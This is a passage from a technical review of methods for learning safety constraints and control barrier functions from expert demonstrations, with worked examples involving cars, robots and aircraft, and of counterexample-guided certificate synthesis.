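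The condition for recovering the constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, and the constraint must actually restrict each one. The more modest aim is to do well on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But the guarantee is an average over tasks, so it gives little protection on an unusual task, and less on one chosen because the learned boundary is wrong there.

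The test used a simulated four-legged robot that could walk through the walls of a maze but was penalised for doing so. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

### Mixing safe demonstrations when the goals are unknown

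Often nobody recorded what the demonstrators wanted. Drivers choose different routes and have different tastes in speed. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the goal altogether. They assume that every demonstrated policy is safe and that each limit applies to a weighted sum of features, averaged over what the policy does. If **f**(*π*) lists the expected total of each feature under policy *π*, limit *j* has the form

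*φ*ⱼ · **f**(*π*) ≤ *ξ*ⱼ,

where the learner knows neither the weights *φ*ⱼ nor the threshold *ξ*ⱼ. (In their version, later steps count for less.)

Suppose two people drive a delivery robot, and the features are metres driven in a pedestrian area and the number of hard stops. The first driver averages 40 metres and 2 stops per trip, and the second averages 10 metres and 6 stops. Any limit that both satisfy has some weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *ξ* with

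40*a* + 2*b* ≤ *ξ* and 10*a* + 6*b* ≤ *ξ*.

Adding these and halving gives 25*a* + 4*b* ≤ *ξ*. So a policy that averages 25 metres and 4 stops is safe whatever the weights and threshold are, even if it follows a route that neither driver took. The same argument works for any weighted average of the two drivers' averages, so every point on the line segment between them is safe. With more drivers, the safe region is the convex hull of their averages.

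Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger region is safe without further assumptions. A policy that averages 10 metres and 2 stops lies outside the hull, although on each measure it matches whichever driver did better. The method does not assume that less of a feature is better. A robot that rarely stops hard, for example, might be failing to stop for people.

The guarantee rules out false acceptances only for limits on averages. A robot that drives 100 metres among pedestrians on every fourth trip and none on the others averages 25 metres per trip, but it breaks a rule that allows at most 50 metres on any one trip. An absolute ban avoids this problem if the banned event is itself a feature, because mixing policies that never cause a collision gives a policy that never causes one.

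The choice of features matters as much here as the choice of hypothesis class did for the closure. The shop's L-shaped rule is not linear in the amount and the days, so a mixture of permitted refunds can have the same average amount and days as a forbidden refund. The rule becomes linear if every combination of amount and day is a separate feature, but then the agent can approve only combinations that staff have approved before.

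The averages also have to be estimated from recordings. For two features scaled between 0 and 1, two demonstrators, two limits and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound of Lindner and colleagues requires about 4,400 recorded trips per demonstrator to keep any excess over a limit below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The largest possible total per feature is 10.

Lindner and colleagues prove that learning a penalty and subtracting it from the reward can fail to enforce a limit. Suppose a robot may use a shortcut on at most half of its trips. Under a fixed penalty, taking the shortcut scores better than not taking it, worse, or exactly the same. If the scores are the same, always taking the shortcut scores as well as taking it half the time, so the penalty does not enforce the limit.

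In a driving simulator, their method learned from left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car stood still before the junction, which is a false refusal. Because the method isn't given the goal, it is confined to mixtures of past behaviour, and Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task.

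### Learning where failure can no longer be avoided

When the goal is known and the learner produces a region of forbidden states, that region is usually not the set of things the demonstrator must not touch, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it can no longer avoid a crash. That state is not in the failure set, which contains only the states in which the car has already hit the wall, but it is in the backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set and every state from which the system can't be sure of avoiding it, whatever the system does, if disturbances such as wind are at their worst.

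Qadri and colleagues start with a lemma about two drivers who have the same goal. One must stay out of the failure set, and the other must stay out of the whole tube, which includes the failure set and the states from which the car would end up in it. The first driver's best policies never enter the tube, because doing so would lead to failure, so forbidding the tube doesn't change them. The second driver avoids the failure set by avoiding the tube. Both drivers therefore have the same best policies, and no number of optimal demonstrations can show which rule they were following.

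With disturbances, failure from inside the tube is certain only in the worst case, but the first half of this argument treats it as always certain. A driver helped by a favourable wind might pass through the tube unharmed, and the equivalence would not hold if the demonstrations included such a drive.

Their theorem describes what one round of an idealised version of the game then learns. Both the demonstrator and the learner maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness in their actions. At first the learner has no constraint, so its policy visits every state with some probability. The learner then trains the best possible classifier to separate its own states from the demonstrator's. This classifier gives a state *s* the value

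*ĉ*(*s*) = log(*ρ*₀(*s*)/*ρ*_E(*s*)),

where *ρ*₀ and *ρ*_E measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit it. The value is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes. The demonstrator never enters the tube and, thanks to the random bonus, visits every state outside it with some probability. The states with infinite values are therefore the tube.

The theorem requires the demonstrator to visit every safe state, but no real driver demonstrates every permitted combination of position, heading and speed. A safe state that the demonstrator never visits also gets an infinite value, so the learner forbids it along with the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations from many tasks weaken the requirement, because only the combined set has to cover the safe states.

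To test the result, they simulated a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car had a nominal speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while a less agile version had limits of 0.7 on both. The difference matters most when the car faces the obstacle, because the agile car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it, but the other can reverse at only 0.1.

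For each version, the researchers trained the method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tube on a grid of 8 million points. The tube was larger for the less agile car. In the plots, the learned regions resemble the tubes. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to safe states that the 200 tasks did not cover.

The numerical evidence is less clear. Qadri and colleagues plot accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) as bars averaged over three random seeds, but give no values in the text. According to the caption, these scores compare the learned region with the failure set. A high score would not show that the method had learned the tube, particularly for the agile car, whose tube is close to the obstacle itself. Support for the theorem therefore comes from its proof and the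 visual resemblance.

### Moving the boundary to a faster or slower system

The tube changes from car to car, even though the wall stays in the same place. Another car, whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, can stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres. At that speed, this car is safe 30 metres from the wall, but the car with weaker brakes is already in its tube.

Qadri and colleagues work out what happens when an engineer learns the boundary on one system and trains a policy for another. A boundary learned on a weaker car makes a stronger car too cautious, because it forbids states from which the stronger car could still stop. A boundary learned on a very agile car is roughly the failure set. By their lemma, this boundary does no harm to a slower car whose policy accounts for the consequences of each action, because the policy must stay out of the forbidden region for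 the whole trip and so learns to brake earlier.

They add that a boundary from a moderately agile system would make a less agile one too cautious. Their own definitions suggest otherwise, at least over an unlimited horizon. The less agile system's tube contains the more agile one's, so a less agile system that can stay out of its own tube forever also stays out of the other, and the transferred boundary adds no restriction.

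They do not discuss the following danger, which is an inference from their result. Many deployed systems use a filter that checks only whether the current state is inside the boundary. Suppose engineers learn the boundary from the car with strong brakes and use it in a filter on the car with weak ones. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the filter accepts the state. It intervenes at 25 metres, which is 15 metres too late. This is a false acceptance, even though the boundary was correct for the car with strong brakes.

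The second car can be the same car with a heavy load or on an icy road. Either changes its stopping distance, and engineers can't detect this change from position and speed alone. To use the boundary safely, they must recompute which states the car has to avoid under the new conditions, or use a control barrier function to show that some available action always keeps the car inside a given set of states.

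Demonstrations from several systems might help separate the effect of the obstacle from the effect of each system's dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each system and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The intersection approaches the failure set if at least one system is very agile. But it also makes the filter's problem worse, because it removes the margin that a slower system needs.

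Lindner and colleagues' guarantee carries over more easily, because their limits apply to features such as speed and distance from other cars. If the limits stay the same, a policy whose feature averages in the new environment fall inside the old hull is still safe. They learned limits among very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive ones. Their method stayed safe, while policies that copied the demonstrators became unsafe.

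### When the demonstrator is careless or the assumed goal is wrong

Suppose the warehouse demonstrator took aisle C only to talk to a colleague, aisle B is allowed, and the only forbidden aisle is a fourth one, D, which no demonstration has entered. The learner wrongly concludes that B is forbidden. If its family of rules allows exactly one forbidden aisle, it then also concludes that D is guaranteed safe, which is a false acceptance. The closure uses only the permitted demonstrations, so it would have left both B and D undecided.

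Chou and colleagues guard against this with an allowance *δ*. If a demonstration may cost up to 1 + *δ* times as much as the cheapest permitted trajectory, the learner infers that a trajectory is forbidden only if it costs less than the demonstration divided by 1 + *δ*. With *δ* = 0.25, a 30-metre demonstration rules out only routes shorter than 24 metres, including the 20-metre route. With *δ* = 0.6, the cut-off falls to 18.75 metres, so the detour no longer shows that the 20-metre route is forbidden. The designer has to choose *δ* based on knowledge of the demonstrator.

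In one test, a person guided a robot arm in virtual reality. As evidence of a forbidden region, the learner used only trajectories whose cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's, and it could leave some of them unexplained if no region fitted them all. It still overestimated the forbidden region somewhat, partly because nobody knew exactly how far from optimal the person's demonstration was.

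The other two methods tolerate poor demonstrations better. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their demonstrators' actions, the learner did not recover the exact constraint, but its policy outperformed the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. Lindner and colleagues' method allows any degree of inefficiency as long as the demonstrator is safe, though inefficient demonstrations can make the hull grow more slowly.

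Deciding which part of a better trajectory is forbidden also takes judgement. In Peng and Billard's (2024) *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, the learner starts with the states on such trajectories unlabelled, then marks as forbidden mainly those further than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated states. Peng and Billard describe this distance as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region and admit that choosing it can be tricky. If it is set to zero, almost everything the demonstrators did not visit becomes forbidden.

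*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level and aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method estimates the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and uses a value low enough that the true fraction probably exceeds it. With evidence equivalent to 9 safe judgements and no unsafe ones, that value is 0.79 at 90% confidence. With 99 safe judgements it rises to 0.98, so more demonstrations loosen the constraint. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations. But a neural network produces the counts of safe and unsafe judgements by comparing trajectories, so the stated confidence depends on how accurately the network measures their similarity.

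None of these adjustments corrects a mistaken assumption about the demonstrator's goal. If a driver prefers smooth roads and the learner assumes that the driver wants the shortest route, every short, bumpy road looks forbidden. More demonstrations from the same driver will seem to confirm that these roads are forbidden.

### Learning from imagined violations

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that uses only safe demonstrations and does not need to know the system's dynamics in advance. It first learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. Starting from a demonstrated state, it randomly changes the recorded actions and uses the model to predict the next 24 steps. If the altered actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's, including an estimate of later rewards, the learner treats the predicted trajectory as forbidden, without anyone having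 to carry it out.

The demonstrations themselves are a second source of information. If a small change of action would increase the reward further and the demonstrator does not make it, a constraint probably rules it out, so the boundary should run close to that point. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a typical constrained problem, express this as equations.

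Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered trajectory with a higher return must contain a violation. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, the dynamics model is exact and the estimate of later rewards is correct. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the selected trajectories against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% contained a violation. In one task, none of the selected trajectories broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

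Training a constraint on both the KKT conditions and imagined violations corrects the errors that come from using either alone. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the true rule permitted 77% of the recorded steps in a test set. A constraint trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99% of them, one trained only on imagined violations permitted none, and one trained on both permitted 68%.

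The full method reduced violations on all five tasks compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may include violations. For the speed-limited robot, violations fell from 88 to 3 steps in every 1,000. For a two-legged walker, they fell only from 170 to 74, far from a guarantee of safety. The constraint learner trained only on safe data, but the policies also trained on recordings that could include violations.

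Zhang and colleagues also replaced the known reward with a learned approximation. In a task with a limit on position, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000 when the approximation matched only the reward's values. They fell to 51 when it also matched how the reward changes with each state and action. A designer would need to know the true reward to train the better approximation, so this method does not help when the goal is unknown. The test also does not cover a goal that is wrong altogether.

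Zhang and colleagues list the dynamics model as one of their method's limitations. The altered trajectories are meant to depart from the demonstrations, so they reach states for which the model has no data. Unless the designer makes the model pessimistic about unfamiliar states, it may predict a high reward that the real system could never achieve, and the learner will then forbid a trajectory that breaks no rule.

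## Certifying that a system can stay inside a boundary learned from demonstrations

A boundary can separate permitted states from forbidden ones perfectly and still fail to keep a system safe. The car in the previous section, for example, had not yet hit the wall but could no longer stop in time. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that it may therefore be impossible to certify every state outside the unsafe set. The designer has to find a smaller set, called a control invariant set, where from every state some action keeps the system in the set.

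### The barrier condition

A control barrier function proves that a set has this property. Let *x* be the state of the system and *u* the action, and suppose the state changes at the rate

*dx*/*dt* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

where *f* describes how the system moves by itself and *g* how actions affect it. The designer proposes a function *h* and the set *C* of states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state in some open region containing *C*, an available action *u* satisfies

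∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. The *α* on the right-hand side is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, such as *α*(*h*) = *h*/2. Deep inside *C*, where *h* is large, the condition allows *h* to fall quickly. At the edge *h* cannot fall, and just outside it has to rise. If a controller always chooses actions that satisfy the condition, and its choices vary smoothly enough with the state, a system that starts in *C* stays there because *h* never drops below zero. This property is called forward invariance.

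For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed. The obvious choice is *h* = *d*, which is positive until the car hits the wall. But at 20 metres per second this *h* falls by 20 per second however hard the driver is braking at that moment, and close to the wall the condition doesn't allow so fast a fall. A better choice subtracts a stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/8.

This assumes the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, slightly less than their maximum of 5. If the driver brakes at a rate *b*, *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/4, which is −20 + 5*b* at 20 metres per second. If *α*(*h*) = *h*/2, then at 120 metres *h* is 70 and may fall by up to 35 per second, so the driver need not brake. At 70 metres, *h* is 20 and may fall by only 10 per second, so *b* must be at least 2. At 50 metres, *h* is zero and *b* must be at least 4, which is still within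 the brakes' limit.

A designer can build a safety filter from such a function. The filter works with any controller, even an unsafe one, and changes a proposed action only if that action breaks the condition, and then as little as possible. For systems of this form, the filter solves a small optimisation problem that a computer can handle in real time.

The formula for the car depends on knowing where the wall is. When nobody can write down the forbidden states, the designer has to learn *h* as well.

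### Covering the demonstrations with balls

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to do this with a proof. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics *f* and *g* and has recorded pairs of states and actions. Every recorded state must lie in the interior of the safe set *S*, which contains the states that break no rule. (*S* is the acceptable set for states, and it includes states from which a crash is already unavoidable.)

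The method places a ball of radius *ε* around every recorded state. Together, the balls form the covered region *D*, and the proof assumes that all of *D* lies in *S*. Robey and colleagues note that a designer can ensure this by choosing a smaller *ε* or leaving out states near the edge of *S*, but that takes some knowledge of where the edge is. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) rely on the same idea in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* and explain that it implies the expert keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe boundary. This distance resembles the known gap *τ* that Garov and Chaudhuri needed, and the refund rule has no such known gap.

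The demonstrations can't confirm this assumption. If one recorded state is in fact forbidden, the method treats a whole ball around it as safe.

The next step is to surround *D* with a thin layer and label sampled points in it unsafe. A computer can generate these points on a grid, so nobody has to visit them. Many may be acceptable states, but they are labelled unsafe to force *h* below zero all around the covered region, so that the certified set *C* cannot extend beyond it.

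The learner then looks for a function *h* that satisfies three constraints:

- *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *γ*_safe at demonstrated states well inside *D*
- *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≤ −*γ*_unsafe at the sampled points in the layer
- ∇*h*(*x*ᵢ) · (*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *g*(*x*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ) + *α*(*h*(*x*ᵢ)) ≥ *γ*_dyn at every demonstrated state, where *u*ᵢ is the action the demonstrator took there.

The three *γ*s are positive margins. The third constraint requires the demonstrator's action to satisfy the barrier condition by a margin, which shows that a suitable action exists. This constraint is easiest to satisfy when the action moves the system towards the interior, so Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrators show how to move away from unsafe states. A driver who never leaves the middle of the lane, for instance, doesn't show how to return to it.

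The first constraint leaves out demonstrations near the layer because *h* can only rise from −*γ*_unsafe to *γ*_safe over some distance. If *h* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, that distance is at least (*γ*_safe + *γ*_unsafe)/*L*.

### From the samples to the states between them

So far the constraints hold only at a finite number of points. The limit *L*, the Lipschitz constant of *h*, extends them to the states in between. Suppose that every state *x* in the layer is within a distance *ε̄* of some sampled point *x*ᵢ. Then

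*h*(*x*) ≤ *h*(*x*ᵢ) + *Lε̄* ≤ −*γ*_unsafe + *Lε̄*,

which is negative if *L* is less than *γ*_unsafe/*ε̄*. By the same argument, *h* is at least zero throughout the ball around each inner demonstration if *L* is at most *γ*_safe/*ε*.

For the barrier condition, let *q*(*x*) be the left-hand side of the third constraint with the action fixed at *u*ᵢ. If *q* changes by at most *γ*_dyn/*ε* per unit of distance, it can't fall below zero within the ball, so the demonstrator's action at the centre satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the ball.

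If all three limits hold, *h* is a valid control barrier function on the covered region. The certified set *C* lies inside *D*, which rules out false acceptances as long as *D* lies inside *S*. *C* also contains the balls around the inner demonstrations, which limits false refusals. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that a finite sample can rule out violations when slopes are limited, whereas without that limit the permitted rate of violations reaches zero only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

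The constraints do not restrict *h* beyond the layer, so it may be positive there. Robey and colleagues exclude such states from *C* by definition, but a filter that checks only the sign of *h* would not exclude them. Before relying on such a filter, the designer must therefore ensure that the system starts in the covered region.

### A worked example in the plane

Robey and colleagues tested the method on a system with two coordinates, both of which had to stay at or below 1. Some demonstrations followed circles of radius 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. Others started at a radius of 0.47 and moved inwards, or started at 0.13 and moved outwards, to show how to return to the band between. The points labelled unsafe lay on two other circles, of radius 0.1 and 0.5.

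The spacing was *ε* = 0.01666 for the demonstrations and *ε̄* = 0.0333 for the unsafe points. The margins were *γ*_safe = 0.1, *γ*_unsafe = 0.3 and *γ*_dyn = 0.01. These numbers determine how steep the functions may be:

| Condition | Margin ÷ spacing | Slope allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is negative in the layer | 0.3 / 0.0333 | below about 9 |
| *h* is at least zero near inner demonstrations | 0.1 / 0.01666 | at most about 6 |
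| The barrier condition holds in the covered region | 0.01 / 0.01666 | at most about 0.6 |

The first two limits are well above the slope that *h* needs. *h* has to rise by 0.4 over a distance of about 0.167 between the unsafe points and the nearest of the three circles, an average slope of 2.4. The limit of 0.6 is much lower, but it applies to *q* rather than *h*.

After fitting *h*, Robey and colleagues found that all the conditions held at every sample. Their check used the gradient at each sample as the local slope, but the theorem needs the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding ball. The difference may be slight because the function is smooth and the balls are so small, but a complete proof would have to bound it.

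The certified set was a ring between radius 0.23 and 0.40, which made up a little over half the area of the covered ring between 0.13 and 0.47. The actual safe set is far larger and includes the centre of the ring, where the method had labelled points unsafe only because no demonstration went there. Robey and colleagues propose dropping such labels when every path from the centre to a forbidden state passes through the certified ring, because the controller can then stop the system at the ring.

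They also ran the system with the learned filter along circular paths of different sizes. It reproduced the expert's behaviour on the path of radius 0.3 and converged to the certified ring on the others, even when it started well outside the covered region. Robey and colleagues suggest that the smoothness they imposed on *h* may help it generalise, but they observed this convergence only in simulation. The theorem doesn't apply that far out, and a different *h* that satisfied the same constraints might send the system elsewhere.

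### What it costs to cover a region

The covered ring is 0.93 across, or 56 times the spacing of 0.01666. Covering a square of that width takes on the order of 56², or about 3,100, points. In six dimensions, the same spacing takes on the order of 56⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Robey and colleagues observe that demonstrations reduce the number needed in practice because experts use only a small part of the possible states, but the certificate then covers only that part.

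*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage of this kind as arguably the most popular way to obtain a deterministic guarantee in one step. The paper's own method divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with samples at the corners. The error allowance for each triangle depends on its size, so the samples need to be dense only where the condition is hard to satisfy. The paper tests the method on two-dimensional systems. The method cannot certify a set if the system moves from one point on the set's edge to another, because the error allowance requires every step from the edge to lead inwards.

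Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduce the number of samples needed by spacing them farther apart in the interior. Suppose time moves in steps and, at every sampled state, the next value of *h* is at least 0.01 plus 0.9 times its current value. The next value is then at least 0.01 from a sampled state on the edge, where *h* is 0, and at least 0.1 from one where *h* is 0.1. The second state has ten times as much room for error before *h* becomes negative, so samples around it can be ten times as far apart. Even so, the number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the dimension. Much of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, where samples must be closest together. In a 20-dimensional cube, 88% of the volume is within 5% of the cube's width from a face.

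A strong assumption about the dynamics can keep the number of simulator queries from growing exponentially with the dimension. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a monotone traffic network, for example, adding cars to one road never leaves another road emptier later. If raising any part of an unsafe state always gives another unsafe state, the learner can divide the space into cells and make a limited number of checks at their boundaries. Under mild conditions on the cells, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the dimension. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

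This is much like the assumption that produced the refund agent's staircase. But demonstrations alone are not enough, because the method also needs a known unsafe set and a simulator that can start from any state.

A designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, set the margins with conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to estimate how badly the constraints fail on new ones. With high confidence, at least a chosen share of points drawn from each sampled region then stays within the estimated limit. In simulations of a simple vehicle, training on 1,000 samples gave 98.8% safe runs with this method and 90.5% with fixed margins. With 10,000 samples, fixed margins did slightly better, at 99.7% against 99.4%. The guarantee applies to randomly drawn points and does not cover points that an optimiser might select.

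### Two aircraft

Robey and colleagues' second set of experiments simulated two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart. The position and heading of each aircraft made up a six-dimensional state. One set of demonstrations came from an automatic controller with a known barrier function, started from 400 random states, and the other came from people steering both aircraft in a browser game.

A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned *h* from each set. In the test, the two aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle, facing each other, and would have collided under the ordinary controller. With either learned function, they avoided each other from every starting position tried. A barrier function derived by hand also prevented collisions but let the aircraft pass closer together, so the learned functions were more cautious.

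This is good evidence that the method can work with human demonstrations, but it is not a certificate. Robey and colleagues report no check of the theorem's conditions for the aircraft, and 400 runs cannot supply anywhere near 3 × 10¹⁰ points. Training a neural network also turns the constraints into penalties, which training may not reduce to zero. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the norms of its weight matrices, is very loose. The barrier condition depends on how fast the network's gradient changes, which Robey and colleagues knew no general way to estimate except by sampling after training. Later researchers have developed ways to verify a trained network directly.

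The learner also had information that many projects lack, because the designers had already specified where the collisions were. They drew its unsafe samples from states in which the aircraft were no more than 0.55 apart.

### Driving with an uncertain model and a camera

A real car's dynamics are never known exactly, and its controller has to estimate the car's position from sensors. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey et al., 2021) extends the theorem to both problems. The designer supplies a model of the dynamics, a map from camera images to states, and an upper limit on the error of each. The barrier condition must then hold with enough margin to cover the worst errors within those limits.

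In the wall example, the driver at 70 metres had to brake at a rate of at least 2. If the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres, the true *h* may be 2 lower than it appears, which lowers its permitted rate of fall from 10 to 9 and raises the minimum braking to 2.2. If the brakes may also deliver 0.5 less than the driver asks for, *h* could fall 2.5 per second faster, and the minimum rises to 2.7. With large enough errors, the required braking would exceed what the brakes can deliver, and no certificate would be possible at that state.

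The proof assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state and that the error limits hold for every image the car might see. Fog can make either assumption false. Error limits estimated from familiar images may not hold for unfamiliar ones, so the designer also has to determine whether those limits can be trusted outside the data.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. Sampling unsafe points from a layer around the demonstrations is difficult when the demonstrations form an irregular cloud, so they relabelled the outermost demonstrations as unsafe instead. Their algorithm finds states that are among the 200 nearest neighbours of few other states, and they set its threshold so that it relabelled 40% of the data.

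In the first version, the controller received the car's exact state. It kept the lane from most starting positions on a course outside its training data, but one run ended in a collision. In the second version, a neural network estimated the car's distance from the lane centre from dashboard images, while the controller still received the true speed and heading error. This controller strayed further from the lane centre than the expert, which had access to the full state.

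Lindemann and colleagues set the limit on the camera error to 0.1 and showed the network's accuracy only on training images. Their algorithm also accepts a function that meets the theorem's conditions "satisfactorily", since meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, because they didn't show that all its conditions held for the car.

### Finding better unsafe labels

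Both of these methods can label a state unsafe just because it is at the edge of the data. Vishwakarma and colleagues avoid a separate layer by training *h* to tell the expert's states from those that the learner visits while it practises. This requires recordings of the expert's states but not of its actions. But it assumes that everything the learner does is unsafe, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and that assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves. They also penalise steep slopes in *h* during training, which encourages a low Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one.

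Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, label states as safe or unsafe based on what the expert avoided. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics and has a reference controller that pursues the expert's goal without regard for safety. Their method adapts the game of Kim and colleagues to infer a constraint from the differences between the expert's behaviour and the controller's. It then runs the controller in simulation, uses the constraint to label the states the system reaches, and trains a neural barrier function on these labels. Qadri and colleagues showed that an ideal version of this inference would yield a constraint that excludes the whole backward reachable tube. The remaining states would be exactly those in which a barrier function can keep the system.

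Yang and Sibai compared their method with that of Lindemann and colleagues and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that collided or entered a forbidden state, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
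| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with a fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The older method marked part of the region the expert had visited as unsafe for the simple robot, so the robot never collided but seldom reached its goal. The quadrotor hit the ground in most runs. It has six state variables, and the training set contained at most 18,000 states (60 runs of up to 300 steps each). The covering argument would need far more, so these results don't test the theorem, but they show how the method can perform with the amount of data a project might realistically collect. An alternative that trains in-distribution barrier functions did little better on the quadrotor, with collisions in 66% of runs.

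Yang and Sibai's method had a 17% collision rate on the quadrotor, partly because of a shortcut that postpones training the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, the rate fell to 9%, still well above the 1.5% achieved with true labels. Yang and Sibai write that neural barrier functions are generally easier to design and scale but lack guarantees of correctness, and they offer no proof that theirs is correct.

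Their method is also sensitive to the threshold for classifying a state as unsafe under the inferred constraint. They recommend trying several values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data. A designer who compares these values by their collision rates has to know which states count as collisions, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify those states.

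## Searching for counterexamples to a learned certificate

A certificate can satisfy its condition at every point a designer tests and still break it on half of all states. Suppose the state is a single number *x*, and the certificate is valid only if a condition value *q*(*x*) is never negative. Let

*q*(*x*) = 0.2 cos(20π*x*),

and suppose the designer samples *x* at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Every sample gives 0.2, but halfway between samples *q* is −0.2.

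The covering argument of the previous section would have ruled out this certificate. No state is more than 0.05 from a sample, so a verified Lipschitz bound of 4 would keep *q* at or above 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0. The true constant is 0.2 × 20π, or about 12.6, so no sound check could verify a bound of 4. But a tight bound is hard to compute for a neural network, and dense sampling takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a solver to search for violations directly.

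### Adding counterexamples to the training data

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed, so that the state changes at a known rate *dx*/*dt* = *f*(*x*). It is a function *B* that meets three conditions within a chosen domain:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- *B*(*x*) > 0 at every unsafe state
- *B* is falling wherever *B*(*x*) = 0.

The signs are the reverse of those for *h* in the previous section. For the system to reach an unsafe state, *B* would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. In a neural barrier certificate, *B* is a neural network.

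Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, train such a network in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner first fits *B* to 500 or 1,000 random states. A solver then searches the whole domain for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it proves there is none, *B* is a valid certificate. Otherwise it returns a violating state, and the program adds that state and a cloud of nearby points to the training data, shifting the points in the direction that makes the violation worse. The learner then trains again. The loop may run forever without finding a certificate, but if the solver is correct, any certificate it accepts meets the conditions at every state in the domain.

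On a laptop, the loop found certificates for eight systems with 2 to 8 state variables, in 14 to 170 seconds and at most eight rounds. For a three-variable obstacle-avoidance problem, it took about 20 seconds and 500 initial samples, while an earlier method that trained on a uniform grid and verified only at the end needed over an hour and about 2.1 million samples.

Peruffo and colleagues also tried a standard numerical optimiser, which produced candidates for five of the eight systems. The solver verified one of these, found a counterexample to another and ran out of time on the other three, so the optimiser's report of success did not prove that a candidate was valid.

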